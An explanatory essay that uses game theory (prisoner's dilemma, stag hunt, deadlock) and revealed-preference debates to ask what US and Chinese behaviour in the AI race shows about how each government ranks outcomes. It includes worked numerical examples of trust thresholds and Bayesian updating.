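# Inferring governments' payoff rankings over AI outcomes from observed state behavior

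## What outcomes do governments rank, and which rankings make a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Political scientists used it during the Cold War to describe the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and some writers now use it to describe the competition between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI). To do so, they need a payoff ranking for each government, which is its order of preference among the outcomes that the two governments' choices can jointly produce. Outsiders cannot observe this ranking, so they have to infer it from budgets, export rules, negotiating positions and speeches.

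Governments' rankings are hard to infer from their behavior because different rankings can lead to the same behavior. One government may race to build advanced AI because it wants a lead whatever its rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Another may race only because it expects its rival to, and would prefer that both hold back, as in a stag hunt.

### The four outcomes

Suppose that each of two governments has two options. Racing means developing advanced AI as fast as possible, at some cost to safety. A government that races might clear the way for its companies' largest training runs, subsidise chips and power plants, and accept shorter testing before release. Restraint means holding development below the fastest pace to reduce its dangers, for instance by capping the size of training runs or making developers wait for safety tests. The two pairs of options produce four outcomes, and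 a letter stands for the value that one particular government puts on each. (The letters abbreviate the traditional names: reward, temptation, punishment and sucker's payoff.)

- R is mutual restraint. Progress slows in both countries, and neither gains much on the other.
- T is racing while the rival restrains. The government gets a lead, with whatever military and commercial advantage that brings, but its own hurried systems may still fail or escape control.
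- P is mutual racing. Both governments spend heavily and cut corners, and neither can count on a lead.
- S is restraining while the rival races. The government falls behind, and its own caution does not protect it from an accident in the rival's laboratories.

When the United States gets T, China gets S, and vice versa. A payoff covers everything a government cares about, including safety and prestige, so how it ranks the payoffs depends on how large it believes AI's dangers and rewards are.

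Officials sometimes write such lists. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built a line, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost (T). If Russia alone built one, Britain would be much worse off (S). If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off than before (P). W. G. Nicholson, who wrote the memorandum, concluded that building was the better choice on balance. Jervis pointed out that Nicholson had left out the case in which neither side built (R), which strongly biased the analysis. Since P meant spending money for no gain, Nicholson presumably preferred R to P. His ranking fits a prisoner's dilemma if he thought the advantage of building alone was worth the cost (T above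 R), and a stag hunt if he did not (R above T). The memorandum does not show which he preferred.

### Three rankings and their equilibria

A strategy is dominant if it gives a government a better result than its other option whatever the rival does. Racing is dominant when it is the better reply to both restraint (T > R) and racing (P > S). A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither government can gain by changing only its own choice.

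In the tables below, 4 is a government's best outcome and 1 is its worst. Government A's number comes first. The numbers only rank the outcomes, so the gap between 1 and 2 may be far larger than the gap between 3 and 4.

The prisoner's dilemma has the ranking T > R > P > S. Its name comes from a story about two suspects, each of whom does better by informing on the other, whether or not the other informs too.

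| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Racing gives A a payoff of 4 rather than 3 if B restrains, and 2 rather than 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so racing is the dominant strategy for both governments. Mutual racing is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both would prefer mutual restraint.

The stag hunt has the ranking R > T > P > S. The philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau imagined hunters who can trap a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a rabbit.

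| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A's best reply is to copy B, so neither option is dominant. The game has two Nash equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing. Both governments prefer mutual restraint, but each does best to race if it expects the other to race. Each government's choice depends on its trust, defined as the probability q it assigns to the other's restraint, and on how bad S would be.

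Deadlock has the ranking T > P > R > S.

| Deadlock | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

Racing is each government's dominant strategy and mutual racing is the only equilibrium, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But here both governments prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, perhaps because they think the dangers are small or value fast progress for its own sake.

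All three rankings put P above S, meaning that no government wants to be the only one holding back. Jervis described the prisoner's dilemma as a game with both offensive and defensive incentives to defect, that is, to abandon cooperation. The defensive incentive, P > S, is also present in the stag hunt. The prisoner's dilemma adds an offensive incentive that the stag hunt lacks, T > R, which is the wish to get ahead of a rival who is holding back.

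Two governments may rank the outcomes differently. In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) used names such as "prisoner's dilemma" for one participant's preferences, then built games by combining different preferences. Suppose A has stag hunt preferences and B has prisoner's dilemma preferences. B races whatever A does, so A's best reply is to race, and mutual racing is the only equilibrium. A would restrain if it trusted B to do the same, but that trust would be mistaken. If either government ranks T first, mutual restraint is ruled out in a game played once, even if the other sincerely wants it.

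### Preferring an outcome and preferring an action

A government chooses a row of the table and its rival chooses the column, so neither can choose the outcome alone. A preference for an action ("we should race") is therefore different from a preference for an outcome ("we would like to be the only one racing"), and is only weak evidence of it. A government that races may rank mutual restraint first (a stag hunt with little trust), second (a prisoner's dilemma), or third (deadlock).

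Jervis gave several reasons why a hunter who likes stag best might still leave his post. He may think that another hunter does not understand the situation, cannot resist chasing a rabbit, or doubts a third hunter. If he voices this suspicion, the others become more likely to desert, which makes it more reasonable for him to desert too. All of this can happen even if every hunter prefers stag. States, unlike Rousseau's hunters, also have to worry that a government that accepts the status quo today cannot bind its successors to accept it.

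A government with prisoner's dilemma preferences ranks R above P, so it can sincerely favour a treaty on mutual restraint. But it would also prefer to break that treaty if its rival kept it. Support for an agreement is therefore good evidence against deadlock but much weaker evidence of a stag hunt.

### Why the ranking matters for policy

In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance alone achieves nothing, because a government that is certain of its rival's restraint still prefers to race. The payoffs have to change. If the letters stand for amounts rather than ranks, and a government that races in breach of an agreement is caught with probability d and then loses F, racing against a restrained rival yields T − dF on average. Restraint is then the better reply once dF exceeds T − R. If T is 10, R is 8 and inspectors catch half of all breaches, F must exceed 4. This only turns the prisoner's dilemma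 into a stag hunt, since P may still exceed S and each side still has to believe that the other will comply. Restraint becomes dominant only if the penalty also applies to a government that races against a racing rival, and dF exceeds P − S too.

Repeated interaction can partly substitute for a penalty, because a government that cheats today may lose its rival's cooperation tomorrow. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, added the condition that one round must not substantially alter the payoffs of the next. Yearly military budgets roughly meet this condition, but a surprise attack does not, since it changes what both sides can do afterwards. If a lead in AI lets a government widen that lead, the race is more like a surprise attack, and the prospect of future retaliation offers less protection than it did in negotiations over missile numbers.

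In a stag hunt, each government already wants to restrain itself if the other does, so it needs assurance rather than the threat of a penalty. Inspections and early warning help by showing that the other is complying. It also helps to make S, the outcome for a government that restrains itself while the other does not, less frightening. Jervis took an example from the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviets got the bomb first. The two camps disagreed about S, and a government that shares the advocates' view needs far more assurance before it holds back.

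In deadlock, governments have no restraint agreement to enforce or to reassure each other about. Oye noted that coordination cannot benefit both sides if even one prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The remaining option is to change how a government ranks the outcomes. Oye's example is the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), in which American negotiators tried to teach their Soviet counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction. A similar effort over AI would try to persuade a government that mutual racing is more dangerous than it thinks.

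A government that ranks mutual restraint first can end up worse off by misjudging its rival's ranking in either direction. If it restrains because it believes the rival also ranks mutual restraint first, but the rival ranks T first, it gets S. If it races because it expects the rival to exploit its restraint, but the rival would have held back, both get P when they could have had R. *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) traces a state's dilemma to this uncertainty, since the state presumably knows its own preferences but not its adversary's, and so does not know which game it is playing.

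### How the games entered the study of arms races

The first formal models of arms races did not include preferences. In Lewis Richardson's 1919 equations, each state builds arms at a rate set by the threat it perceives and its population's resistance to the expense (Fearon 2011, *Arming and Arms Races*). States in these models react automatically, so their behavior gives no evidence of what they want. Prisoner's dilemma models let states choose, and Fearon lists a 1971 article by Glenn Snyder among the works that applied them to arms races. Game theory had little influence on American nuclear strategy in the 1950s, despite the popular belief that it did. O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, looked for the models that the strategists were supposed to have used and found almost none.

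Jervis's 1978 article established the stag hunt alongside the prisoner's dilemma. According to O'Neill, most game theorists had never heard of the game or thought it trivial, because one of its equilibria is ideal for everyone. Political scientists recognized sooner that it was interesting, because governments apparently do end up at the worse equilibrium, each fearing that the other will arm.

Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the conflicts to which scholars apply them. Two years later, Oye built on this warning by advising scholars who see conflict to consider deadlock before asking why a common interest went unrealised. The advice also applies to AI, because anyone who asks whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt has already assumed that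 both governments rank mutual cooperation (R) above mutual defection (P), which rules out deadlock.

Fearon also objects that prisoner's dilemma models leave out the accumulation of arms over time and the option of using them. AI capabilities accumulate too. A two-by-two table is a good way to state what a government wants, but it doesn't forecast well how a race will unfold.

### The dispute over AI

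In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) of the University of Hong Kong advocate the stag hunt reading of the American and Chinese race. They argue that a true race needs a prize that only one side can enjoy and that neither can easily keep from the other. AI models fit badly, they say, because a company can refuse foreign users, as OpenAI did with China, and anyone can run the openly licensed models of the Chinese company DeepSeek without depriving anyone else. They conclude that the two countries would gain more by working together, both in trade and in preventing dangerous mistakes, than either can alone.

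The opposing reading, which ranks T first, is harder to attribute to anyone in such exact terms. Babic and Wong attribute the competitive view to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who has argued that export controls are essential to slow China and ensure that the United States wins. They also cite President Trump, who said in July 2025 that America started the AI race and will win it. Amodei is probably the closest to a named proponent, though neither man compares a lead with mutual restraint in these remarks.

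Babic and Wong's argument does not rule out the prisoner's dilemma. They reject a race modelled on two drivers speeding towards a cliff, which is the game of chicken (T > R > S > P). In chicken a government would rather fall behind than have both sides race, and Downs and colleagues had already dismissed that game as an unrealistic model of a sustained arms race. Babic and Wong also point out that two countries can run the same model, but this is little evidence of whether a government would give up a military lead if its rival agreed to do the same. They argue mainly from what the two countries stand to gain, and a government may see its interests differently. Amodei's position does not settle the ranking either, because export controls meant to keep the United States ahead suit a government that ranks T first just as well as one that would prefer mutual restraint but expects China to race.

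## Why does racing look the same in both games?

Racing, like export controls, is compatible with either ranking. Even a government that strongly wants mutual restraint will race if it sufficiently doubts that its rival will hold back, and its payoffs determine how much doubt is enough.

### The trust threshold

Let the letters stand for amounts rather than ranks, since a government that is unsure of its rival has to consider how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose that both governments choose at the same time, and that one of them gives probability q to the other's restraint. If it restrains, it gets R with probability q and S with probability 1 − q. If it races, it gets T with probability q and P with probability 1 − q. Restraint is the better choice when

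qR + (1 − q)S > qT + (1 − q)P.

Moving the terms in q to the left and the terms in 1 − q to the right gives

q(R − T) > (1 − q)(P − S).

The left side is the expected cost of racing against a rival that would have held back. The right side is the expected cost of holding back against a rival that races. In a stag hunt both R − T and P − S are positive, so solving for q gives a threshold between 0 and 1:

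q > q* = (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

In a stag hunt, a government holds back only if its trust exceeds q*. This threshold rises with P − S, the harm of being the only one to hold back, and falls with R − T, the amount by which the government prefers mutual restraint to a lead. The formula does not include R − P, the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing. A government may therefore consider a race far worse than an agreement and still need a lot of trust before it holds back.

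In a prisoner's dilemma, R − T is negative, so the left side of the inequality is never above zero. Since the right side is never below zero, no level of trust makes restraint the better choice.

Take one government of each kind, and let both put the chance of the rival's restraint at 60%.

| | R | T | P | S | Restraint is worth | Racing is worth | Threshold q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
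| Stag hunt | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 2/3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 4.8 | 6.2 | none |

At 60% trust, both governments race. The stag hunt government would switch at 70% trust, because restraint would be worth 4.5 to it and racing 4.4. The prisoner's dilemma government would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. An outsider who cannot observe trust sees two identical choices. The outsider also cannot tell from the choice how badly a government wants an agreement. If R were 16 and T were 15 in the stag hunt, the government would still need more than two-thirds trust to prefer restraint, so it would race at 60%.

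*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) derives the same condition in terms of mistrust. In its model, a government is either "normal", with stag hunt preferences, or "bad", with prisoner's dilemma preferences, and it knows only its own type. The payoffs are R = 1, P = 0, T = g and S = −l. Restraint is rational for a normal government only if the probability that its rival is bad is at most 1 / [1 + l/(1 − g)]. On that scale, the stag hunt payoffs in the table become g = 2/3 and l = 2/3, so that maximum probability is one third, the complement of the two-thirds threshold.

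In this model, a government may distrust its rival because it suspects the rival is bad, or because it thinks the rival is normal but frightened. Suppose everyone knows that A is normal, but A thinks B is probably bad. A races, and B, foreseeing this, races too, even though B has no doubts about A's preferences. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when neither side has much mistrust.

### What an observer learns from a race

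Bayes' rule describes how to revise a probability after seeing new evidence. The odds after an observation equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the observation's probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

Suppose an observer starts out considering the two rankings equally likely, and thinks that a stag hunt government falls below its threshold 80% of the time. Out of 100 governments, all 50 with prisoner's dilemma preferences race, and so do 40 of the 50 with stag hunt preferences. Of the 90 that race, 50 have prisoner's dilemma preferences. Seeing a government race raises the probability that it has prisoner's dilemma preferences from 50% to only about 56%. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.8, or 1.25.

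The observer would learn far more from restraint. Ten of the 100 governments restrain, and all ten have stag hunt preferences. A prisoner's dilemma government might also restrain by accident, perhaps because its legislature failed to pass a budget. If that happened 2% of the time, eleven governments would restrain instead of ten, and observing restraint would still raise the probability that a government has stag hunt preferences from one half to 10/11, or about 91%.

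The 80% figure is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Share of stag hunt governments below their threshold | Probability of a prisoner's dilemma after seeing racing |
|---|---|
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 95% | 51% |

Observers should treat racing as fairly strong evidence of a prisoner's dilemma if they think governments in a stag hunt usually trust their rivals, but as very weak evidence if they think such trust is rare.

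### How often would a stag hunt government race?

One reason to expect a high figure is that racing is often less risky than restraint. In the stag hunt, mutual restraint is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, meaning that both governments prefer it to the other equilibrium, mutual racing. But mutual racing may still be risk dominant. In a symmetric game, this means that racing is the better choice for a government that has no idea what its rival will do and puts the chance of restraint at one half. This happens whenever q* is above one half, or equivalently whenever P − S is greater than R − T. With the stag hunt payoffs above, the expected payoff at even odds is 4 for racing and 3.5 for restraint, so mutual racing is risk dominant. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, the game theorists who defined both concepts, proposed in 1988 that rational players would choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium.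 Harsanyi withdrew the proposal in 1995 in favour of risk dominance.

*The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) shows that slight uncertainty about military technology can turn this tendency into a certainty. In the paper's model, two countries face a prisoner's dilemma if the technology favours attack and a stag hunt if it favours defence. Each country observes the technology separately, and at least one does so with a small error.

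A country with a low enough reading is sure that it faces a prisoner's dilemma, so it defects. A country whose reading is just above that level thinks its rival's reading is equally likely to be lower or higher than its own, so it expects defection with a probability of at least about one half. If defection is risk dominant, that is enough to make it defect too. The same reasoning applies to a country with a slightly higher reading, and then to the next. In the only equilibrium, every country defects, including countries that are certain that both face a stag hunt and that the other knows it.

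Real leaders do not follow such chains of beliefs about beliefs. Acharya and Ramsay use the chains as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions about how others see them. If governments with stag hunt payoffs did reason this way, they would always race, and an observer would learn nothing about their payoff rankings from seeing them race.

The result depends on both countries choosing without seeing what the other does. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also study a version in which one government moves first and the other reacts, with a small chance of mistaking restraint for aggression. Racing first is less tempting in this version because a rival that sees it will race too, leaving the first mover with P instead of T. With the stag hunt payoffs above, a 5% chance of a mistake and equal mistrust on both sides, a normal government that moves first restrains if it thinks the chance that its rival is bad is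 below about 58%. When both choose at once, the limit is 33%. AI development probably lies between the two versions, since governments can watch each other's budgets and export rules but see much less of what happens inside laboratories.

### Why further years of racing add little

A stag hunt government that is frightened enough to race this year will probably be frightened next year, partly because its own racing has alarmed its rival. Each later year of racing is therefore weaker evidence of a prisoner's dilemma than the first. If the government's trust in one year had nothing to do with its trust in the year before, every year of racing would multiply the odds of a prisoner's dilemma by 1.25, and the probability would be about 90% after ten years. If a stag hunt government that starts racing never stops, the later years have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 56%. If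 it has a 5% chance of stopping each year, ten unbroken years of racing raise the probability to about 66%.

A small loss of trust can be enough to set this off. Suppose that A has the stag hunt payoffs above and thinks there is a 70% chance that B has stag hunt preferences too. At first, A expects any stag hunt government to hold back, so it puts the chance that B will hold back at 70% and holds back itself. Then A sees B race. If A now accepts that stag hunt governments race 80% of the time, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that B is one of them to about 65%, just below A's threshold of two thirds. Even if A assumes that a stag hunt government in B's position would hold back from now on, A's best choice is to race. B then has the same reason to lose trust in A.

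Neither government has reasoned badly. Kydd (1997) reached a similar conclusion in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, using a formal model of an arms race in which a state's military buildup gives even an unbiased rival good reason to fear that state more.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky show how a single misreading can make a race permanent. In the repeated version of their model, the governments take turns to move first. This example uses the same payoffs and the same 5% chance of misreading restraint, and both governments are normal but start with a 20% suspicion that the other is bad. A moves first and shows restraint, but B mistakes this for racing. B's suspicion rises to 83%, so B races when it moves first in the next round. A sees B race without knowing that B misread the earlier move. A's suspicion rises to 72%, which is lower than B's because A allows for the possibility that B was reacting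 to a mistake. That is still above the 58% limit, so A races on its next turn. B expected this from both a bad government and a normal one that had just seen its rival race, so B's suspicion does not change. Both governments race in every later round.

Once normal and bad governments behave identically, neither the governments nor an outside observer can learn anything more from watching them. However, the model assumes that each government cares only about the current round. A government that cared about the future might risk a loss now to test its rival.

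Long races would be better evidence under other assumptions. If both governments can see when one has misread the other, two normal governments eventually settle into restraint with probability 1, unless they were too suspicious to try it at the start. An endless race would then be strong evidence that at least one of them does not have stag hunt preferences. It would also be evidence of this if governments remembered only the latest round. They would then periodically try restraint again, because a long conflict could have begun with an accident at any point and so is little evidence about the rival. However, Acemoglu and Wolitzky consider the first assumption usually unrealistic. A country is unlikely to know, for example, whether its rival regards its military budget as normal or as a provocation.

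Theorists also disagree about how many races are between two stag hunt governments that fear each other. Kydd concluded in 2005 that conflicts between states that seek only security are probably a small proportion of all conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that this holds for a game played once but not for their version with short memories. In that version, as misreadings become rarer, they start fewer conflicts, but each misreading damages trust more and the resulting conflict lasts longer, so the share of time spent in conflict does not shrink to zero. If they are right, an observer should not assume that a long race probably involves a government that ranks T first.

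### Spirals that cause a conflict and spirals that reveal one

In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) restated two models from his 1976 book on perception in international politics. In the spiral model, two states could settle their differences, but each exaggerates the other's hostility and relies on threats, which confirm the other's fears. In the deterrence model, an aggressive state underestimates its opponents' willingness to fight, and their offers of compromise encourage it because it sees them as weakness. The First World War inspired the spiral model and the Second World War the deterrence model, though Jervis thought each model only approximated the war that inspired it.

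In the spiral model, both governments have stag hunt payoffs but little trust in each other, while in the deterrence model at least one government would exploit a rival's restraint. Jervis thought supporters of the two models disagreed less about theory than about what particular states wanted.

An escalating race does not settle that disagreement. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* defines a spiral as any conflict process that feeds on itself, a definition that does not depend on what each side wanted at the start. Jervis likewise warned that a spiral process does not prove the spiral model, since rising tension may reflect an underlying conflict rather than cause it. His example was the United States and Japan, whose hostility grew through the 1930s and ended in the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor. Misperceptions were common on both sides, but Japan preferred to risk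 defeat rather than give up its dominance of China, and the United States preferred to fight rather than accept that dominance. Each new threat mostly revealed that their goals had been incompatible from the beginning.

Historians have the same kind of dispute about the Seven Years' War. Patrice Higonnet argued that nobody wanted the war, and that Britain and France turned a trivial quarrel into a major one by countering each other's moves. Geoffrey Blainey replied that control of North America was at stake from the start, and that both sides started small because each expected to win easily. Both accounts fit the same escalating series of moves.

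Governments are poor judges of this question when they are involved. Jervis observed that when another state does something unexpected and unwelcome, decision-makers usually conclude that they misjudged its motives, not its situation. As American troops advanced towards the Yalu River on China's border during the Korean War, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said there was no danger of China intervening to defend itself, because the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders took this as proof of its unremitting hostility. A government in an AI race would make the same kind of mistake if it treated a rival's racing as proof that the rival ranks T above R, when the rival may be responding to the government's own racing.

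A buildup can push a peaceful rival below its trust threshold, which makes the weapons look necessary. Richard Perle, then an aide to Senator Henry Jackson, ignored this possibility when he argued for arming. He said that if the Soviet Union was aggressive, the United States would need the weapons, and if it was not, the only consequence would be wasted money.

### Races between governments with different rankings

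A stag hunt government also races against a rival that ranks T first. Here A has the stag hunt payoffs from above and B has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, with A's payoff first:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 6, 6 | 1, 7 |
| A races | 5, 3 | 3, 5 |

If one government has prisoner's dilemma payoffs and the other has stag hunt payoffs, mutual racing is the only equilibrium. To an outside observer, this race looks the same as one between two governments with prisoner's dilemma payoffs, or between two with stag hunt payoffs that each fear the other will race.

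An observer can apply the even odds and the 80% figure to each government separately. If both race, the probability that both have prisoner's dilemma preferences is 5/9 × 5/9, or about 31%, which leaves a 69% chance that at least one of them would prefer mutual restraint to a lead. The 31% is probably too high, because the calculation treats the two decisions as independent, and a stag hunt government is more likely to race if its rival does.

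Lowering R, the payoff for mutual restraint, from 6 to 4 turns the prisoner's dilemma into deadlock. Racing still gives a higher payoff than restraint, 7 versus 4 if the rival holds back and 5 versus 3 if the rival races. Governments with either ranking therefore always race, so seeing a government race, however often, doesn't change the relative odds of the two rankings. If an observer starts by giving each of the three rankings a probability of one third, seeing a government race leaves the prisoner's dilemma and deadlock at about 36% each and the stag hunt at about 29%.

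The starting odds therefore matter a great deal. Oye advised considering deadlock first, citing the medical school saying that a doctor who hears hoofbeats should think of horses before zebras. However, an observer cannot learn whether deadlock is the common case in AI by counting years of racing.

### What racing does rule out

A government that chooses to race must have less trust than its threshold requires. (Whether choices reveal preferences at all is a wider debate.) Rearranging the earlier inequality gives a limit on how much it can prefer mutual restraint to a lead:

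R − T < (P − S) × (1 − q)/q.

At 60% trust, a government races only if R − T is less than two thirds of P − S. At 90% trust, R − T must be less than one ninth of P − S. A racing government therefore cannot both have high trust in its rival and prefer mutual restraint over a lead by a margin that is large compared with the harm of falling behind. Good evidence that a racing government was almost sure of its rival's restraint would make a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock much more likely.

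*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in almost every field, is so dangerous that it is a stag hunt, which the paper calls a trust dilemma. In its example, the United States is close to building such a system and believes there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If not building counts as restraint, American trust is 80%. The stag hunt government in the table above would restrain at that level. If the United States raced with those beliefs, it could still have stag hunt preferences, but only if R − T were less than a quarter of P − S. The paper's argument concerns the ranking that governments ought to have given the dangers, so a government that sees the dangers differently may not have that ranking.

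Racing also rules out a government that prefers restraint whatever its rival does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, include this possibility in a model of two states that either race towards superintelligence or pause. One state, the frontrunner, may be ahead of the other, the laggard. The model has four possible situations, depending on the size of the gap, the advantage of winning, the cost of losing control of the technology and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build it:

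- In "Safe Harmony", both states pause.
- In "Subversion", the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.
- In "Trust", a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable.
- In "Preemption", only a mutual race is stable.

If both states race, and each is responding sensibly to the other, they could be in Preemption or Trust, but not in Safe Harmony or Subversion. Roussel and colleagues find that Preemption is most common when the states are nearly level, so a close contest is some reason to favour it over Trust. They also note that the prisoner's dilemma is only one case of Preemption, which also covers mixed pairs such as A and B above.

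## Can a government's preferences be read from its choices?

An observer can infer a limit on R − T from a government's decision to race only if the observer knows how much the government trusts its rival. Economists use a method called revealed preference to infer preferences from choices, but they developed it for shoppers, who do not have to guess what a rival will do.

### Why the method suits shoppers

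In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson set out to remove utility from economics. Economists then explained purchases by the utility buyers got from them, though most thought nobody could measure it. Samuelson wanted to reach the same predictions from rules about observable choices. One rule is that if a shopper buys basket X when she could have afforded basket Y, she does not buy Y on another day when she could have afforded X.

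As Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that a stricter version of this rule has the same implications for demand as utility theory. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices. Samuelson had wanted to eliminate utility, but his work led to tools for estimating it, which economists now use to predict choices they have not yet observed.

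The method works because a shopper who chooses apples gets apples. Models of consumer choice usually also assume that buyers know everything relevant about what is on sale. Governments sometimes choose under similar conditions. A finance ministry that cuts the road budget to pay for hospitals gets fewer roads and more hospitals, so an observer can reasonably conclude that it cared more about hospitals. But when a government races, its rival determines whether it gets T or P, so the government is not choosing between them.

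Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argued that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. He thought its defenders had turned a legitimate concern that theories be testable into a mistaken ban on mentioning anything subjective. The main objection is that choices depend on both preferences and beliefs, so nobody can infer the preferences without knowing the beliefs. Beck gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because she mistakes it for avocado. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will predict her next meal badly. Similarly, if a government races because it wrongly believes that its rival is racing in secret, an observer who concludes that the government wants a lead will misjudge how it would respond to inspections.

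Even with better information, some preferences could not be read from choices, because the chooser doesn't control the outcomes they concern. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, repeats an example of Hausman's in which Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth, and she decides whether to accept. Darcy wants her to accept, but that choice is hers, so no choice of his could reveal his preference. Hausman (2015), in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, pointed out that the prisoner's dilemma has the same feature. Each player prefers that the other cooperate, but neither controls whether the other does.

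The four outcomes of an AI race form six pairs, but even a government that is certain of its rival's move can choose within only two of them. It can choose between R and T if the rival will restrain, and between P and S if the rival will race. Whether a government prefers R to T distinguishes the stag hunt from the prisoner's dilemma. Its choice could in principle reveal that preference, but only if it was almost certain that its rival would restrain. Whether it prefers R to P distinguishes the prisoner's dilemma from deadlock, but no government can choose between those two outcomes alone, because they differ in both governments' moves.

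### Sen's objections

The economist Amartya Sen questioned whether choices always express preferences. He argued in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) that economists exaggerated how hard it is to learn people's preferences by asking them, and underestimated how hard it is to learn them by watching what people do. He complained in *Rational Fools* (1977) that economists expected a single ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare, idea of what should be done and actual choices, even though these can differ.

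The same distinctions apply to governments, which may not prefer what is best for their countries. *The Manhattan Trap* ranks the outcomes by American interests, but someone who studies American budgets and export rules wants to know which ranking explains the government's choices.

Sen also distinguished sympathy, where concern for others affects a person's own welfare, from commitment, where people act on a principle even if it leaves them worse off. Commitment would make restraint weaker evidence of stag hunt preferences. In the earlier example of 100 governments, if 10% of prisoner's dilemma governments held back because they had promised to, observing restraint would raise the probability of stag hunt preferences to only 67%, not 91%.

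The game theorist Ken Binmore would reply that motives of this kind belong in the payoffs. On this view, a government that gives up a lead to keep its promise ranks R above T, so its choice matches its preference. This is consistent with defining a payoff to cover everything a government cares about. But the observer then learns only how the government ranks a lead that requires breaking a promise. The government might rank a lead quite differently if it could gain one without breaking a promise.

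### Defining payoffs by choice

Binmore goes further and defines payoffs by choices. In his example, Adam and Eve each choose between a cooperative strategy, Dove, and an aggressive one, Hawk. If Adam would choose Hawk after learning that Eve had chosen Dove, the theorist writes down a higher payoff for that outcome than for mutual Dove. Binmore thinks it is a mistake to say that Adam chooses Hawk because its payoff is higher, since the payoff only records what he would choose. It follows that nobody can cooperate in a true one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because players who cooperated must have been playing some other game.

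Applied to AI, this definition means that a government ranks T above R if it would race on learning that its rival was certain to hold back. This makes the ranking's meaning clear and identifies the situation an observer should look for, but it doesn't help the observer find out what the government would do there. Lehtinen accepts payoffs defined by hypothetical choices but notes that they provide no way to discover anyone's actual preferences. Hausman similarly complained that economists who switch from actual to hypothetical choices have given up the aim of relying only on what they can observe.

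Defining payoffs by the choices players actually make in the game would be worse. Lehtinen gives a small game in which the first player avoids the branch containing her favourite outcome because she knows the second player would not let her reach it. An AI race can have the same structure. Suppose A has stag hunt preferences and moves first, while B has prisoner's dilemma preferences. A races because B will race whatever A does. An observer who took this to mean that A prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint would conclude that A has deadlock preferences, although A ranks mutual restraint first.

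Backward induction solves a game by reasoning from the last move to the first. Binmore concedes that any behavior in a finite game where players see every move is compatible with it "if we are allowed to fill in the payoffs after the event". Similarly, an analyst who is free to choose the payoffs after watching an AI race can fit a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or deadlock to it.

Some philosophers have recently defended revealed preference by describing options in terms of what the chooser believes. Johanna Thoma's version, which Beck discusses, would treat racing when one expects a rival to race as a different option from racing when one expects the rival to hold back. But an observer would still have to know the government's beliefs to tell which option it chose, and could not infer those beliefs from its behavior without already knowing its preferences.

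Beck adapts another of Thoma's examples, about a woman who drinks coffee on ordinary days but tea before important meetings to steady her nerves. Someone who saw her only on ordinary days would conclude that she always preferred coffee, and none of the choices they saw would contradict this. Observers of a long race may be in the same position. If they have only seen the government act when it distrusted its rival, their observations will be consistent with it always preferring to race, even if it would not race against a rival it trusted.

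### What statements can add

*Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) argues that preferences and beliefs are real phenomena, like electrons, and not just redescriptions of behavior. If so, choices are only one kind of evidence about them, and what people say is another.

Officials can make statements comparing outcomes they have never had the chance to choose. A minister who has never seen the rival hold back can still say whether the government would then hold back too, or whether mutual restraint would be better than mutual racing. Officials may also explain what they believed when they chose, which can't be read from the choice alone. But they may leave out the comparison that matters, as Nicholson did in his railway memorandum.

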